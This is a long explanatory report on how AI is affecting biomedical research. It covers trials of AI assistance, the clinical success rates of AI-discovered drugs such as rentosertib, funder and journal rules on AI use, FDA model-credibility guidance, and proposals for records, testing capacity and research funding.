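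Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use LLMs and the internet, and 76 only the internet. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

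So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction. The LLM group's plausible likelihood of finishing ranges from about a quarter of the comparison group's to 2.6 times it.

The LLM group finished one task, growing cells, about six days earlier on average than the internet group. In that task, 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues found no significant time difference for the other individual tasks or for the core sequence. Because they compared several tasks, the six-day gain could be due to chance. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so finishing one sooner may partly reflect which they did first.

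Hong and colleagues designed the trial to study biosecurity risks, so they gave the novices no scientific training or supervision. A new student in an ordinary laboratory can ask a colleague for help. An experienced biologist would need less help with routine steps but might make better use of an LLM's advice on difficult ones. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Results could be quite different for trained scientists using current models, but it is hard to judge from earlier hands-on studies, which were rare and mostly either very short or limited to ten people or fewer.

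A much larger experiment tested AI feedback on manuscripts. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 31,020 preprints from the first half of 2024 into two groups and emailed authors AI-written comments on the preprints in one group. Over the next month, those authors posted 0.005 more revisions per paper than those in the other group, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. The abstract reports this as a 12.55% increase, which is correct but sounds larger because few authors in either group posted revisions that month.

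The other group received no email, so some authors may have revised only because the email reminded them of the paper. Others may never have opened it, which would make the comments look less useful than they were. The experiment didn't measure time saved. Revising a paper takes time, so the comments may have slowed the authors' work even if they improved the papers.

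## Drug development and clinical trials

A faster experiment or a better hypothesis helps patients only if it leads to a treatment that works. Developing a new drug usually takes more than ten years, and most candidates that reach human trials fail. Trials are therefore the most demanding test of AI in biomedicine, and their results take the longest to arrive.

### From target to approval

Drug developers start with a target, usually a protein they think drives the disease. They look for molecules that act on it, then alter the best ones until one is potent, apparently safe and easy for the body to absorb. This molecule becomes the preclinical candidate. If it passes further safety tests, including tests in animals, it enters clinical trials. In phase 1, researchers check its safety, often in healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they look for the right dose and for signs that the drug works in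 patients. In phase 3, they test it against a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Regulators then decide whether to approve it.

Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, and the clinical trials alone take a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*.

Estimates of how many drugs pass each phase vary. The table's general figures come from *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*, and its figures for cancer drugs come from Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The table also includes rough figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as given in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026).

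| | All drugs | Cancer drugs, 2017–2025 | FDA's rough figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass Phase 1 | 52% | 35% | 70% |
| Pass Phase 2 | 29% | 21% | 33% |
| Pass Phase 3 | 54%, including approval | 56% | 25–30% |
| Pass all of them | 8% | 4% | About 6% |

AI mainly shortens the work before Phase 1. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, reports that the 22 drug candidates it produced from 2021 to 2024 took an average of 12 to 18 months from project start, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional discovery. Its chemists made and tested only 60 to 200 molecules per project. The company chose the traditional baseline itself, and the average covers only projects that produced a candidate. If the figures are right, AI saves one to three of the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug.

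AI can do much less to speed up clinical trials than drug discovery. A trial that follows patients for a year takes at least a year, however quickly software found the drug. Failed drugs also account for most of the cost of development. Singhera and colleagues cite an estimate of $85 million to develop one approved cancer drug, or $595 million including failures.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

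Some companies use the term "AI-discovered" whether an AI system chose the target, designed the molecule, or suggested an old drug for a new disease. In a news report excerpted by Human Progress, Professor Deane, a researcher, points out that the term has no agreed definition and that people were heavily involved in every example so far.

In the best-known count, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotechnology companies and found 75 compounds that had entered clinical trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, their definition covered small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines discovered with AI, old drugs repurposed with AI, and any compound aimed at a target found with AI.

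Vorinostat, already a cancer drug, would count as AI-discovered under that definition if an AI company took it into trials for liver fibrosis. A definition that required AI to find both the target and the molecule would exclude most of the field. A search limited to AI companies also misses drugs that large pharmaceutical companies developed with the same tools.

Counting repurposed drugs can change the success rate as well as the total. These drugs have usually been through safety trials before, so they could raise the share that pass Phase 1.

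### Twenty-four drugs in Phase 1 and ten in Phase 2

Of the 75 compounds, 24 had completed Phase 1 and 21 of those had succeeded. Only ten had results from Phase 2, and four had succeeded. The chance of getting exactly k successes among n drugs is

C(n, k) × sᵏ × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where s is the true success rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k drugs from n. Adding up the chances for four or more successes out of ten shows how often ordinary drugs would do at least as well.

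| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Plausible range for the true rate (95%) | 68% to 97% | 12% to 74% |
| Chance of doing this well at the general rate | 0.03% | 32% |
| Chance of doing this well at the FDA's rate | 4% | 43% |

The Phase 2 result provides almost no evidence about whether AI drugs succeed more often than ordinary ones. Their true success rate could be much lower than that of ordinary drugs or more than twice as high. Analysts would need about 140 completed Phase 2 programmes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 40% from the general rate of 29%.

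The Phase 1 result looks better than chance would explain, but the size of the advantage depends on the baseline. The two rates may also define success differently. Industry figures usually count a drug as a failure if it doesn't move to the next phase, even if the company dropped it for commercial reasons. If a count of AI drugs treats such a drug as a success because it was safe, AI will look better than it is. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own announcements, and companies have little reason to publicise failures.

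If the gap is real, there is a sensible explanation. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review, points out that Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, which AI design tools can predict fairly well. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease.

The October review still relies on the 2024 count, and more recent figures seem to add little. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports an analysis by PitchBook, which sells data to investors. The analysis gives the same Phase 1 success rate of 80% to 90%. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI-derived compounds progress through trials at about the same rate as others.

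### Rentosertib from target to Phase 2

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a fatal scarring of the lungs. It is the most informative case because AI played a large part in choosing both the target and the molecule, and the company has published much of the drug's history.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the search for a drug target for fibrosis. A program called PandaOmics ranked possible targets by combining measurements from patients' tissue with networks of gene interactions and text from papers, grants and trials. The team restricted the list to kinases, a class of enzymes that drug companies know well, and filtered for novelty and for proteins that small molecules could reach. The kinase TNIK ranked first.

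PandaOmics also corrected for the number of links each gene had, which should reduce its bias toward well-studied genes. Its developers tested it by training it on older data and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies later pursued. A program can pass this test, like those based on future publications, by predicting what will be popular.

A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit TNIK. Researchers had already published crystal structures of two earlier inhibitors attached to the protein, which made the job easier. The first molecules were potent, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly. Further optimisation produced rentosertib.

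Insilico took about 18 months to get from target discovery to a preclinical candidate. Compared with the company's own baseline of 2.5 to 4 years, that would be a saving of 12 to 30 months. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* uses a baseline of four to five years, which would make the saving 30 to 42 months. Both savings are estimates, because nobody ran the same project without AI.

After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico Medicine ran a small, early Phase 2 trial, called Phase 2a, in China. The company's *AI Meets IPF* reports that 71 patients at 22 sites took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, and serious ones were uncommon. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

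The trial also measured forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. FVC usually falls as IPF gets worse.

| | Patients | Average change in FVC | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 mL | 10.9 to 185.9 |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to 75.6 |

The groups differ by about 119 mL. Combining their margins of error gives a plausible range of roughly −11 to 248 mL, which just includes zero. This rough calculation omits adjustments that a full analysis would make, but it shows how uncertain the benefit is. Two patients' FVC readings changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. In a group of 17, an error of that size in one patient shifts the average by about 35 mL.

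Another doubt is whether rentosertib helps patients who already take nintedanib or pirfenidone, the two standard drugs. In *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the trial, tells Saintsing that it apparently gave these patients no extra benefit. Insilico Medicine reports that the trend was similar with and without the standard drugs. About half the patients took one, so each comparison has only about nine people per group, too few to show who is right. The answer matters commercially because a drug that adds nothing to the standard ones would have to replace them just as they get cheaper.

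### The first Phase 3 patient

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, which it called the first of its kind for a drug from generative AI. The last Phase 2a patient had finished 25 months earlier, in August 2024, and the entire search for the target and the molecule had taken less time than that.

The new phase III trial of rentosertib should settle much of the uncertainty. It will compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). The trial will mainly measure the yearly decline in forced vital capacity (FVC), and will also record how long patients go before their disease progresses.

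Results from a rival drug show why rentosertib needs the larger trial. Johnson (2026), in *ALOFT-IPF*, reports that Bristol Myers Squibb's admilparant slowed the loss of FVC in a Phase 3 trial of about 1,255 people with IPF. The 60 mg dose succeeded, but the reduction in decline at 120 mg was not statistically significant. In rentosertib's Phase 2a trial, the improvement seemed to grow with the dose, which Insilico presents as encouraging, but with about 18 patients on each dose, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

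### Drugs that companies dropped

Development of other AI-discovered drugs stopped before they got as far as rentosertib. The table draws on two reviews, *AI in Drug Discovery* and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, and on a list by IntuitionLabs, a software vendor.

| Drug | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Dropped after Phase 1 despite a good safety record |
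| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Missed its efficacy goals in April 2023 |
| A2A antagonist | Exscientia | Stopped after a competitor's data suggested limited benefit |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Showed limited efficacy |
| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Halted in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths |

In January 2020, DSP-1181 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. IntuitionLabs dates the end of its development to January 2022. MedCity News (2023) reports that trials of AI-discovered molecules for eczema, schizophrenia and cancer all had disappointing results within a single year.

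Most other drugs also fail, so a list of failures can't show that AI drugs fail more often. Developers stopped these drugs for familiar reasons, mostly because the drugs worked too poorly or seemed likely to. The deaths linked to SGR-2921 are a reason not to treat the Phase 1 figures as proof that AI makes molecules safe.

### New targets or familiar ones

TNIK was a new target for IPF, but researchers had studied it for years as a cancer target and had linked it to several pathways involved in scarring. PandaOmics found a new use for a known protein within a class of enzymes that people had chosen in advance.

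Other AI companies have often worked on familiar targets and diseases. CAS notes that DSP-1181 acts on the serotonin 5-HT1A receptor, which psychiatric drugs had targeted for decades. Exscientia stopped its A2A programme because of a competitor's results, so at least one other company was already working on the same idea. About half the trials in the 2024 count were in cancer. *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes the large number of cancer programmes mostly to the wealth of data on kinases and says it doesn't mean that AI works better in cancer. This looks like the streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easiest to look. Early drug research has also shown no clear shift towards proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted, which fits this pattern.

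In *Finding Diamonds in the Rough*, the economist Matteo Tranchero (2023) argues that data-driven predictions of drug targets strengthen companies that already have expertise in the area rather than newcomers, even though newcomers could use them to look up a promising target without knowing the disease. A likely reason is that a list of predicted targets contains many false leads. If 100 genes look promising and five are real, a company that knows the disease may be able to discard 60 of the bad ones before spending any money, while a newcomer has to test all 100 or pick at random.

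On this account, experts can use data to move beyond the best-known targets in their own field, but newcomers have less reason to enter it. Each company could explore more widely within its specialty while the set of companies studying a disease stays the same.

Molecules can also become more alike even when the targets do not. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on past projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca. On the GSK and Sanofi projects, REINVENT, an older program that generates molecules, proposed a more diverse set in each round than the agents did. The agents missed the goal in one of the four GSK projects, which called for a solubility outside the range of the training data.

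None of this evidence compares AI companies with similar companies that don't use AI, so it can't show whether AI narrows the choice of targets. That comparison would also help to interpret the Phase 2 results, because drugs aimed at familiar targets are more likely to succeed. Matching the industry's success rate would be an achievement if AI companies chose unusually novel targets, but a disappointment if they chose familiar ones.

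### Better candidates or better tests

Scannell and Bosley (2016) argue in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that drug companies have put too much effort into testing more candidates and too little into improving how well the tests predict results in patients.

A simplified calculation shows why a slightly better test can be worth as much as a hundred times more candidates. Suppose that test scores and benefit to patients both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them. If a company picks the top scorer from N candidates,

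expected benefit = ρ × m(N),

where m(N) is the average highest value in N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 3.85 for 10,000 candidates and 4.86 for a million. With ρ at 0.4, the best of 10,000 candidates is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million is 1.9 better. Raising ρ to 0.5 also gives 1.9 with only the original 10,000.

Scannell and Bosley also offer a hypothesis for why tests may have got worse on average. Once a good laboratory model of a disease has led to good drugs, companies have little reason to keep working on that disease. They move on to diseases whose models have not yet produced a good drug, often because the models are misleading. Cruwys makes a similar complaint about rentosertib. Insilico used new software but tested the drug in the standard preclinical models for IPF, and most drugs that passed those tests have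 failed in later trials.

At the general success rates, about 12 drugs must enter Phase 1 for each approval. Raising the Phase 1 success rate to 87.5% would cut this to about seven, if success rates in later phases stayed the same. But a company would still need about 6.4 drugs in Phase 2 for each approval, and Phase 2 and 3 trials cost more than Phase 1 trials. Raising the Phase 2 success rate to 40% would cut the number needed in Phase 2 to 4.6.

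Defenders of AI can accept this argument and still expect large gains, because prediction can also improve the tests. An essay in Timmerman Report argues that a model is useful if it changes a decision, such as which experiment to run or which weak project to stop. A model that identifies likely failures before Phase 2 would raise predictive validity directly, even if it designed no molecules. AI can also help companies use human data earlier. Drug programmes whose targets have support from human genetics have been more than twice as likely to succeed, so software that links genes to diseases more accurately could improve the chance of success in Phase 2.

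Faster design has some value in itself because a company that finds a candidate in 18 months can drop a bad target sooner. Scannell's objection applies only if the extra candidates go through the same poor tests.

Clinical trials can also provide better ways to test later drugs. In the Phase 2a trial of rentosertib, Insilico Medicine measured proteins in the patients' blood. COL1A1, which is involved in making scar tissue, fell most in the high-dose group, and patients with larger falls tended to have better lung function. The groups were too small to establish the link. If the link holds in Phase 3, researchers testing the next IPF drug might be able to see within weeks whether the drug is slowing the scarring, and stop early if it isn't.

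## Rules and checks for AI-assisted scientific claims

A drug has to pass the same trials whether a chemist or an AI system designed it, but most claims in biomedical research never face a test that strict. A funder's panel judges the proposal, a journal's editors and reviewers judge the paper, and a regulator gets involved only if a company wants to use the result to support a product. Funders, journals and regulators have all introduced rules on AI since 2023. The funders' and journals' rules mostly cover who wrote the text and who is responsible for it, and barely address how many hypotheses an AI system tried before it found the one in the paper.

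### Grant applications

NIH (2025) announced that, from the 25 September 2025 deadline, it would no longer consider grant applications that were "substantially developed by AI" or contained sections that were. Researchers may still use AI for limited help. If NIH detects AI writing after awarding a grant, it can refer the case for a misconduct inquiry and suspend or end the funding.

The same notice limits each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year, with exceptions for training and conference grants. NIH had evidence that AI had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, but only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025).

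Both rules were still in force in mid-2026. The University of California, San Francisco, makes investigators certify that AI did not substantially develop their application, as UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* (2026) explains. In May, NIH (2026) listed uses of AI that could count as misconduct, such as passing off generated data as measurements or citing papers that don't exist. More guidance is due from the federal Office of Research Integrity. (Anyone searching for it should know that NIH now has to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents, under a policy described in NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026).)

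The ban on AI-written applications will be hard to enforce. The notice sets no threshold for "substantially", and detection software makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 35,000 human-written applications, 350 honest applicants would have to defend themselves.

The cap hasn't reduced reviewers' workload either. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications for the January 2027 funding round, with more to come, compared with a record 33,640 for the May 2026 round. Scientists may be applying more often for reasons unrelated to AI, such as worry about losing their funding. But the cap affects one applicant in 75, so it can't do much about thousands of people each sending one more proposal. To cope, most panels now discuss only 30% to 35% of applications instead of about half. Applications in the middle third can still win funding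 without a discussion, though discussion might have most helped an unusual idea with one enthusiastic reviewer and two doubtful ones.

Some evidence suggests that AI-assisted proposals are more conventional. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed applications from two large US universities and all public awards from NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), comparing proposals by the same investigator. High LLM use, compared with low use, was associated with NIH awards that were about 4 percentile points less distinct from work funded the year before. Applications with high use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to win NIH funding. Once funded, these projects produced about 5% more papers but no detectable increase in highly cited ones.

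When an LLM reworded older abstracts, their distinctiveness scores barely changed, so the ideas themselves seem to have become more conventional. LLM use may not have caused this, because an investigator might write a bold proposal carefully and leave more of a routine one to the software.

NIH's ban on work "substantially developed by AI" probably won't change this pattern. Qian and colleagues estimate that in abstracts with clear signs of LLM use, the LLM had typically modified only 10% to 15% of the sentences, and few people would call that substantial development.

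NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using generative AI, with possible exceptions for accessibility tools. The stated reason is confidentiality, because nobody can be sure where an online tool sends or stores a proposal. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) raises the same concern. Running a model on the funder's own computers would largely remove that concern, so confidentiality alone can't justify a permanent ban.

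### Papers and peer review

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Under *Use of AI by Authors*, AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Authors must tell the journal if they used AI and describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source, and hiding the use of AI can count as misconduct. The committee can't punish anyone itself, so these rules apply only at journals that adopt them.

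Journals differ on the details. The Royal Society's policy, *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, requires authors to identify which elements AI generated. The JAMA Network journals updated their rules in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), their authors may not use AI to generate references, opinion pieces or letters. They also may not use it to create or alter clinical images, unless that is part of the research method and they disclose it.

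Few journals ban AI writing outright. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing, and 1,529 had no policy on it. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

For peer review, ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* is less restrictive than NIH's policy. Reviewers may use AI if the journal allows it, but they must keep the manuscript confidential and tell the journal how they used it. Google DeepMind's essay on AI agents notes that reviewers often use AI in secret despite bans, and recommends testing agents on objective tasks such as finding errors. The evidence so far supports using AI for such tasks rather than for judging hypotheses. AI judges agreed poorly with scientists about which hypotheses were good, but an AI auditor with the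 complete record of an analysis rejected many of the bad runs.

### How many authors disclose AI use

Very few researchers disclose AI use when they submit papers. From September 2023 to May 2025, the JAMA Network asked everyone who submitted a manuscript whether they had used AI. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) reports that AI use was declared for 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts, rising from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 5.7% at 49 BMJ Group journals, although earlier studies had suggested that between 28% and 76% of researchers used AI. Later papers show little improvement. *Lexical Diffusion* found disclosures in 4.4% of articles published in an ophthalmology journal between January 2024 and May 2026,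 while the word-frequency estimate for December 2025 was that LLMs were involved in 89% of biomedical papers.

Studies that compare disclosed AI use with detected use rely on detectors that make mistakes. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*. It flagged 195, of which only six (3.1%) had disclosed AI writing. But in some months before LLMs were widely used, it flagged as many as 2.2% of articles, presumably by mistake. If the false-positive rate were 1%, about 70 of the 195 flagged articles would be false positives, and the disclosure rate would be nearer 5%. The detector also missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed LLM use.

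He and Bu found 76 disclosures of AI use in the full text of 75,172 papers from many fields published since 2023, or 0.1%. This figure is probably too low. They counted statements in the methods and acknowledgements, but many journals ask for a separate statement just before the references, and some ask only for a note in the cover letter. Their count could therefore miss papers that followed the rules.

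Most failures to disclose AI use seem to come from uncertainty about what needs disclosing. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* surveyed eating-disorder researchers and found that 75 of the 110 who used AI had never disclosed it. Of those 75, 60% thought their use too minor to mention and 56% thought disclosure unnecessary. Only 16% worried about how it would look, though people may be reluctant to admit that. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* treats spelling and grammar checks as generally acceptable, and an author could easily put an LLM's rewrite of a paragraph in the same category.

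AI writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy on it as in those without one. Most of the policies allow AI writing, so there was no reason to expect them to reduce it, though He and Bu's title presents this as a failure. The policies did fail on disclosure. Bao and colleagues hoped that honest statements would let analysts separate papers that used LLMs from those that didn't, but at current disclosure rates, the supposedly AI-free group would include many papers that used them.

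Readers also can't learn much from disclosure about whether a finding is true. In the JAMA Network study, half of the authors who declared AI use had used it for language and editing, and only 11.8% for data analysis or statistics. An undisclosed grammar check doesn't harm the evidence. The evidence can be much weaker if an agent tried 100 analyses and kept one, but readers wouldn't discover this from an acknowledgement that only names the agent.

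### The FDA's test for a model

Drug regulators ask more about the model itself. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that companies use to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft has seven steps, and its main idea is that a model is credible only for a stated job, which the FDA calls its context of use. FDA guidance isn't legally binding even in final form, but companies have good reason to follow it because the FDA will judge their evidence.

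One of the FDA's examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Participants in earlier trials had to stay in a clinic for 24 hours after each dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The table follows this example, but some details in the later steps are invented.

| Step | What the company does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
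| 1 | States the question | Who can safely go home after a dose? |
| 2 | Defines the context of use | The model predicts risk from health records and blood tests, and its answer alone decides |
| 3 | Assesses the risk of relying on the model | High, because nothing else checks the answer and an error could kill someone |
| 4 | Plans how to establish credibility | Test the model on patients it has never seen, and count reactions among those it calls low-risk |
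| 5 | Carries out the plan | Run the test |
| 6 | Reports the results and any departures from the plan | Explain, for example, why one hospital's data are missing |
| 7 | Decides whether the model is good enough for this use | Send people home, or change the plan |

The third step sets how much evidence the company needs, based on the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a mistake. In another of the FDA's examples, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A mistake could hurt someone, but staff also test samples from each batch, so the model has less influence and the company needs less evidence.

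Even if none of 300 people the trial model called low-risk had the reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which may be too high. The company could then test more people, or have a doctor review each case to reduce the model's influence.

The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery. Insilico Medicine could choose TNIK as a target with any software it liked, because the trials would show whether the choice was right. This makes sense for safety, but it means no regulator checks whether AI is steering companies towards the same targets.

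In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed on ten shared principles for AI in drug development. They include a clear context of use, checks in proportion to risk, good records of data, and monitoring after a model goes into use. The principles are broad and don't specify how well a model must perform. Both agencies had already accepted an AI tool, AIM-NASH, for the narrow purpose of helping pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a fatty liver disease. A pathologist still has to confirm each score.

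### Checks on the analysis

Outside drug regulation, researchers choose how thoroughly to check AI-assisted work. Medical journals have long required clinical trials to be registered in advance, but there is no such general requirement for laboratory studies or analyses of survey data.

A preregistered plan for an AI agent would need to state the hypothesis and the analysis, as well as the model's version, its instructions and when it must stop. But anyone can explore a public dataset such as NHANES first and register a plan afterwards. The data's owner could prevent this by holding back the newest records until a plan is on file, though that would also delay honest researchers.

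If a log records every hypothesis tried, readers can judge a result even without an analysis plan, because they can correct for all the tests and not only the published ones. Software can record every analysis with almost no effort, including the many that a researcher would forget. Keeping the log complete is harder. A researcher can run an agent five times and submit only the log from the fifth run, so the record is more trustworthy if the service that runs the agent keeps it. Companies may object because a full log would reveal their failed ideas to competitors.

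Held-out data are records withheld from the AI while it looks for patterns. They work well the first time they are used, but an agent that can check 20 useless models against them, revising after each failure, has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the usual 5% threshold. Held-out data also have to be biologically separate from the training data. If both sets contain close relatives of the same protein, a model can pass by memorizing the family.

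Negative controls are tests that should find nothing, such as OpenScientist's run on scrambled data. Scrambling can't detect every kind of error, because it also destroys patterns that are real but misleading. To detect those, researchers can test an outcome that the treatment couldn't have affected. If a flu vaccine seems to prevent deaths in midsummer, when there is hardly any flu, the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

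All these checks are easier with a record that connects each claim to the experiment behind it. Zitnik and colleagues propose a closed loop in which scientists choose the experiments and AI keeps a record linking every result to the hypothesis that produced it. Google DeepMind suggests a shorter version, the "Human-AI Interaction Card", with the prompts and outputs that led to the main insight. Such a card could show that an agent proposed a drug, but not how many other drugs the team tested, so readers need the longer record to work out a success rate. *Disclosure is not documentation* also argues for proper documentation of AI use, and describes current policies as inconsistent and only partly workable.

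### More capacity to test ideas

Better records make claims more reliable but don't produce more experiments, and many scientists have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Google DeepMind wants governments to open public laboratories to researchers with computational predictions to test, and to build automated laboratories that many institutions can share. NSF has put $100 million into a network of such facilities. Google DeepMind has its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays independent scientists to test ideas that its agents helped produce.

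The company has an interest here, because its agents are worth more if someone else pays to test what they suggest. But it acknowledges that automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields, and can't make cells grow faster. If Scannell is right that better tests matter more than extra candidates, some of the money for robots might do more good if spent on better models of disease.

Extra testing capacity won't automatically broaden research. If every laboratory uses its new test slots for the top candidates on the same ranked list, the field will just test familiar candidates faster. Selecting a more diverse set of candidates is a cheap remedy, and a public facility could make it a condition of access.

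The US Genesis Mission is the largest plan of this kind. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It is meant to connect the department's national laboratories, including their supercomputers and experimental facilities, with universities and AI companies. Some of this is directly useful to biologists, such as the powerful X-ray sources that crystallographers already use to find protein structures. The laboratories are much less help to researchers who need mice, tissue samples or patients, and biotechnology is only one of the mission's priorities.

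The mission could also narrow research, because the order told the department to list national challenges, and money tends to follow such lists. Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum point out in *Charting a Course for AI in Science* that resources are flowing to AI-driven work while funding for other research is under threat. Whether the mission adds to total research funding or replaces funding for other work matters as much as how well its AI works.

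### Data on neglected subjects and failed ideas

If AI is most useful where data are plentiful, collecting data on neglected subjects should lead researchers to study them. AlphaFold's release had a similar effect, at least outside drug research. Google DeepMind argues that AI agents strengthen the case for new open datasets and asks whether agents could also help choose which datasets to fund.

Cost is the main objection. An experimental protein structure costs $100,000 or more, so the $100 million that NSF is spending on automated laboratories would pay for at most 1,000 of them. Measurements that cover the whole genome are usually much cheaper per gene, so they may be a better first step. The choice of dataset also matters, because an LLM that favours well-known genes could recommend more data on them, and a committee of famous scientists might do the same.

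Publishing null results would take little extra work, because laboratories have already run the experiments. It would stop others from repeating failed experiments and give future models examples of ideas that didn't work. LLMs now make such results easy to write up. Overloaded reviewers won't welcome more papers, but a short database entry would often be enough.

A null result is useful only if the experiment could have detected the effect. Suppose scientists think a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and they use the usual 5% significance threshold. If a study with 80% power finds nothing, the chance falls to 17%. If a study with 20% power finds nothing, the chance falls only to 46%, so they have learned almost nothing. A database that recorded both as "no effect" could discourage people from pursuing good ideas, and an AI trained on it would repeat the mistake. Each entry should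 therefore include the size of the study and the smallest effect it could have found.

### Funding different approaches

Funders have the most direct influence on how broad research is because they see all the proposals, which no single scientist does. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) indicates that the agency has consulted on limiting how many research project grants one scientist can hold at a time. Such a limit could spread the money over more laboratories, but it would also take some away from productive ones. And more laboratories won't study more questions if they all choose the safest suggestion from similar models.

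Funders can no longer learn much about an applicant from polished writing, so some people want them to pay more attention to track records and interviews. Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Google DeepMind warns that this kind of change could raise costs and favour established scientists.

A funder could instead reserve part of its budget for good proposals that differ from what it has recently funded, using a measure like the one in Qian and colleagues' study. In the example of ten laboratories and two questions, when AI had drawn every laboratory to the easier question, splitting the laboratories evenly between the two nearly doubled the collective value. But the funder would have to turn down some higher-scoring proposals, and applicants would soon learn to present ordinary ideas as unusual.

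Aiken and colleagues want science to have "speed bumps", meaning time for researchers to discuss how to use AI before adopting it everywhere. They also want funders to pay for more research on its effects. Discussion can delay a useful tool, and it can't establish whether a reserve for unusual proposals works. A funder could test this by giving the reserve to half of its review panels, chosen at random, and comparing what the two groups of grants had produced several years later.
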